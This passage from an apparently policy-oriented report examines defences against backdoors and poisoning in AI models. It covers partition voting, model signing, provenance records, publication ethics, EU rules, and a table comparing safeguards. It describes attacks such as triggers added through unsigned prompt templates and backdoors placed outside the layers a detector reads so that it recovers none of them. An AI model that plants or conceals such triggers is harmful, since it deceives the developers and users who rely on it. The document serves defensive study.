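Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. One that NIST lists, Deep Partition Aggregation, divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote among the models. If each poisoned example is in only one part, k examples can corrupt at most k models. Each corrupted model can switch one vote from the winning answer to a rival, so the result can't change if the winner leads by more than 2k votes. Guaranteeing the answer against 250 poisoned documents would therefore require a lead of more than 500 votes, and so more than 500 models. Training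 that many may be affordable for small classifiers, but hardly for large language models.

NIST describes "poison forensics", which traces a triggered failure back to the training examples responsible. Developers can use it after an attack only if they have kept their training data.

Publishers can use several formats to show outsiders how a model was made. Google (2023) recommends SLSA, a specification for signed records of how software was built and from which inputs. A bill of materials lists a model's components and datasets. One such format, CycloneDX, is now the standard ECMA-424 (*What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, 2026). The C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* takes a system for detecting tampering in media files and adapts it to datasets and models.

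Sharif objects that bills of materials offer no cryptographic verification, and that signatures on model files don't cover where the training data came from. Sharif has submitted a draft proposal to the body that develops internet standards, which would link signed records from the training data through to the model's output.

An adopter could learn from such records that a model was trained on a watermarked dataset. But even an accurate list of datasets doesn't prove that the datasets are clean, and data isn't the only way to tamper with training. NIST describes an attack that manipulates the random choices made during training to make a model less accurate on selected classes. A complete record would therefore have to include the source of the random numbers, both for this attack and for the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in a network's random weights.

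### What a signature proves

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign models. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights and settings, and signs the list of hashes. The recipient checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list. Changing a single weight would change a hash and cause the check to fail.

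If the publisher's private key is secure, a successful signature check proves who released the files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that the model has no hidden trigger. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned text and signs the result, every customer's check will succeed even though the model contains a backdoor. A dishonest developer can also sign a model that they backdoored deliberately. Checking the signature does help when a stranger adds a trigger to a well-known model and uploads it under the original developer's name, because the check will fail.

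The Coalition for Secure AI also points out that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Publishers can sign claims about these properties, such as a test score, and customers who discover that a claim was false know whom to stop trusting. A signed statement that a scanner found no backdoor would likewise prove who made the statement, but not that the scanner was right.

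*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the weights but not the templates that wrap a user's message before the model reads it. An attacker could change a template to add a trigger to every message, and the signature on the weights would still be valid. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs prevents the attack in that paper. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model both after training and at publication, since an insider could change it in between.

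Signatures also help only if someone checks them. NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcing the check when a server downloads a model is still manual. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that sites hosting models check signatures on upload and reject releases with invalid signatures or unlisted files. Google has proposed badges for signed models, which would encourage developers to sign, but users could wrongly assume that a badge means a model is safe.

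Signatures are still needed when the hosting site is secure. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, point out that software also travels through mirrors, company servers and offline transfers, where the original site's protections don't apply. A signature can still be checked there, although it doesn't show how the file got there. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that the public log of the signing service Sigstore records who signed a file but not which site distributed it, so investigators may struggle to trace where a bad copy came from.

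Signing can stop someone from passing off their own model as another company's, but it can't replace a watermark as protection against theft. The signature is in a separate file, which a thief can delete before claiming the model as their own.

### What researchers choose to publish

Researchers who study backdoors can limit the danger by using harmless payloads. Kulumba and colleagues worked with Gaperon's existing language switch partly because harmful triggers can make a model behave worse even when they are absent. They also saw no sense in using computing power to plant a backdoor in a model meant for others to build on. Lin and colleagues made their triggers produce a neutral sentence and kept their poisoned examples out of public applications.

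Testing with harmless payloads can mislead researchers about how well a defence works. Microsoft's scanner worked better when the payload was a repeated sentence than when it was insecure code, so testing it on the sentence alone would have overstated its reliability. The spillover that Kulumba and colleagues mention could make such tests understate a defence's reliability, because a harmful backdoor that also worsens ordinary answers is easier to notice. Some tests therefore need realistic payloads, but researchers can run them without releasing the models.

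Those who publish a detector can also publish the attacks that defeat it. Khilar fixed the detection rule in writing before building the triggers for the main test, then tried to evade it. One attack trained models directly against the detector. Another kept the backdoor training out of the layers the detector reads and filled those layers with other changes, and the detector recovered none of the 16 triggers. Khilar published these results and the code, so defenders can learn when not to trust the detector, though attackers can also learn how to beat it.

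The case for withholding attack details is strongest for methods that help a backdoor evade detection or survive cleaning. Basic methods for planting a backdoor have been public since *BadNets* in 2017, so another description adds little, but a tested way around a new scanner could save an attacker a lot of work. Researchers also can't take back a harmful model once others have downloaded it.

However, users may trust a weak defence if nobody can publish attacks on it. NIST cites research on adversarial examples in which Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 existing defences with attacks designed for each one. Openness also helps people build defences. For example, Lin and colleagues tested Locphylax on two backdoored models that Rando and Tramèr had released.

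As a compromise, researchers can stage the release, informing the affected developers and hosting sites first and publishing the details later. In ordinary software, the delay gives the developer time to fix the flaw. It is less useful for a general method of planting backdoors, since there may be no fix. Staged release makes more sense when the attack concerns a particular model or a scanner that many sites use. Lin and colleagues, Rachapudi and colleagues, and Khilar all link to their code in their papers.

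Many papers also include a statement on misuse. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use their findings to make stealthier backdoors, and say they release the work for research only. Such a statement can't control what readers do with the code. It is more useful if it leads researchers to withhold material such as finished models with harmful payloads, while still publishing how the attack works and how often it defeats existing defences. That seems a reasonable default, because defenders need the measurements more than they need the models.

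### Laws and standards

NIST's taxonomy is non-binding guidance. It defines backdoor poisoning as an attack that makes a model misclassify inputs containing a trigger, and it also covers poisoned models from suppliers. NIST calls protecting against such models a critical open problem. It notes that most defences were designed for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern. Its sections on these attacks assume that an attacker plants the trigger, and don't discuss triggers that an owner plants to identify a model.

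According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. These rules apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to an annotated copy of *Article 15*.

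This wording fits an outside attacker better than an owner. A stranger who learns a watermark's trigger and uses it to cause errors would be an unauthorised third party, but a company that plants a watermark in its own model is hardly one. If another company builds a high-risk system on the watermarked model, the model's owner holds a trigger that the system's provider may not know about, and the article leaves unclear whether that makes the owner a third party. The article also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which might rule out some triggers that force wrong answers, whoever planted them.

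The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose models, lists many sources of risk, including models that can evade human oversight, safeguards that attackers can remove and a lack of transparency. Neither this list nor the code's list of specified risks includes hidden triggers. However, the list of sources is explicitly not exhaustive, so a developer could still include such triggers in a risk assessment.

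None of these provisions specifically requires an owner to disclose a planted trigger. A narrow rule could require owners to disclose what a trigger does, but not the trigger itself. An inspector who found an undeclared trigger would then have grounds to demand an explanation.

### Comparing the safeguards

The table compares the safeguards against the five risks that arise because watermarks and backdoors share a mechanism. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above, not results of a common test.

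| Safeguard | Thieves remove watermarks | Someone misuses a watermark's trigger | Watermarks cause false alarms | Attackers disguise a backdoor as a watermark | Attackers copy durable watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning before deployment | May help thieves find the mark | May find the trigger first | Produces the alarms | Finds some triggers, but not their purpose | Finds some triggers |
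| Cleaning without the trigger | Helps thieves | Helps if it erases the mark | Makes alarms less important | Can remove the backdoor despite its label | Durable triggers may survive |
| Licence that allows recorded cleaning | Preserves evidence from honest users only | Lets users remove the trigger | Little effect | Lets users remove the trigger | Little effect |
| Filtering inputs | Lets thieves block ownership tests | Helps if it recognises the trigger | Little effect | Helps if it recognises the trigger | Helps if it recognises the trigger |
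| Limiting what the model can do | Little effect | Limits harmful actions | Little effect | Limits harmful actions | Limits harmful actions |
| Controlling training data | Little effect | Little effect | Can keep out watermarked datasets | Blocks some poisoning | Blocks some poisoning |
| Keeping training records | May support the owner's claim | Little effect | Helps if they declare the mark | Helps if they are complete | Helps trace the source |
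| Signing model files | Thieves can delete the signature | Little effect | Little effect | Identifies the supplier | Exposes changes made after signing |
| Careful publication | May slow thieves | Little effect | Helps if researchers test scanners on watermarked models | Little effect | May slow attackers |
| Current laws and standards | Little effect | EU rules may cover outsiders | Little effect | No specific duty to declare triggers | EU rules require measures against poisoning |
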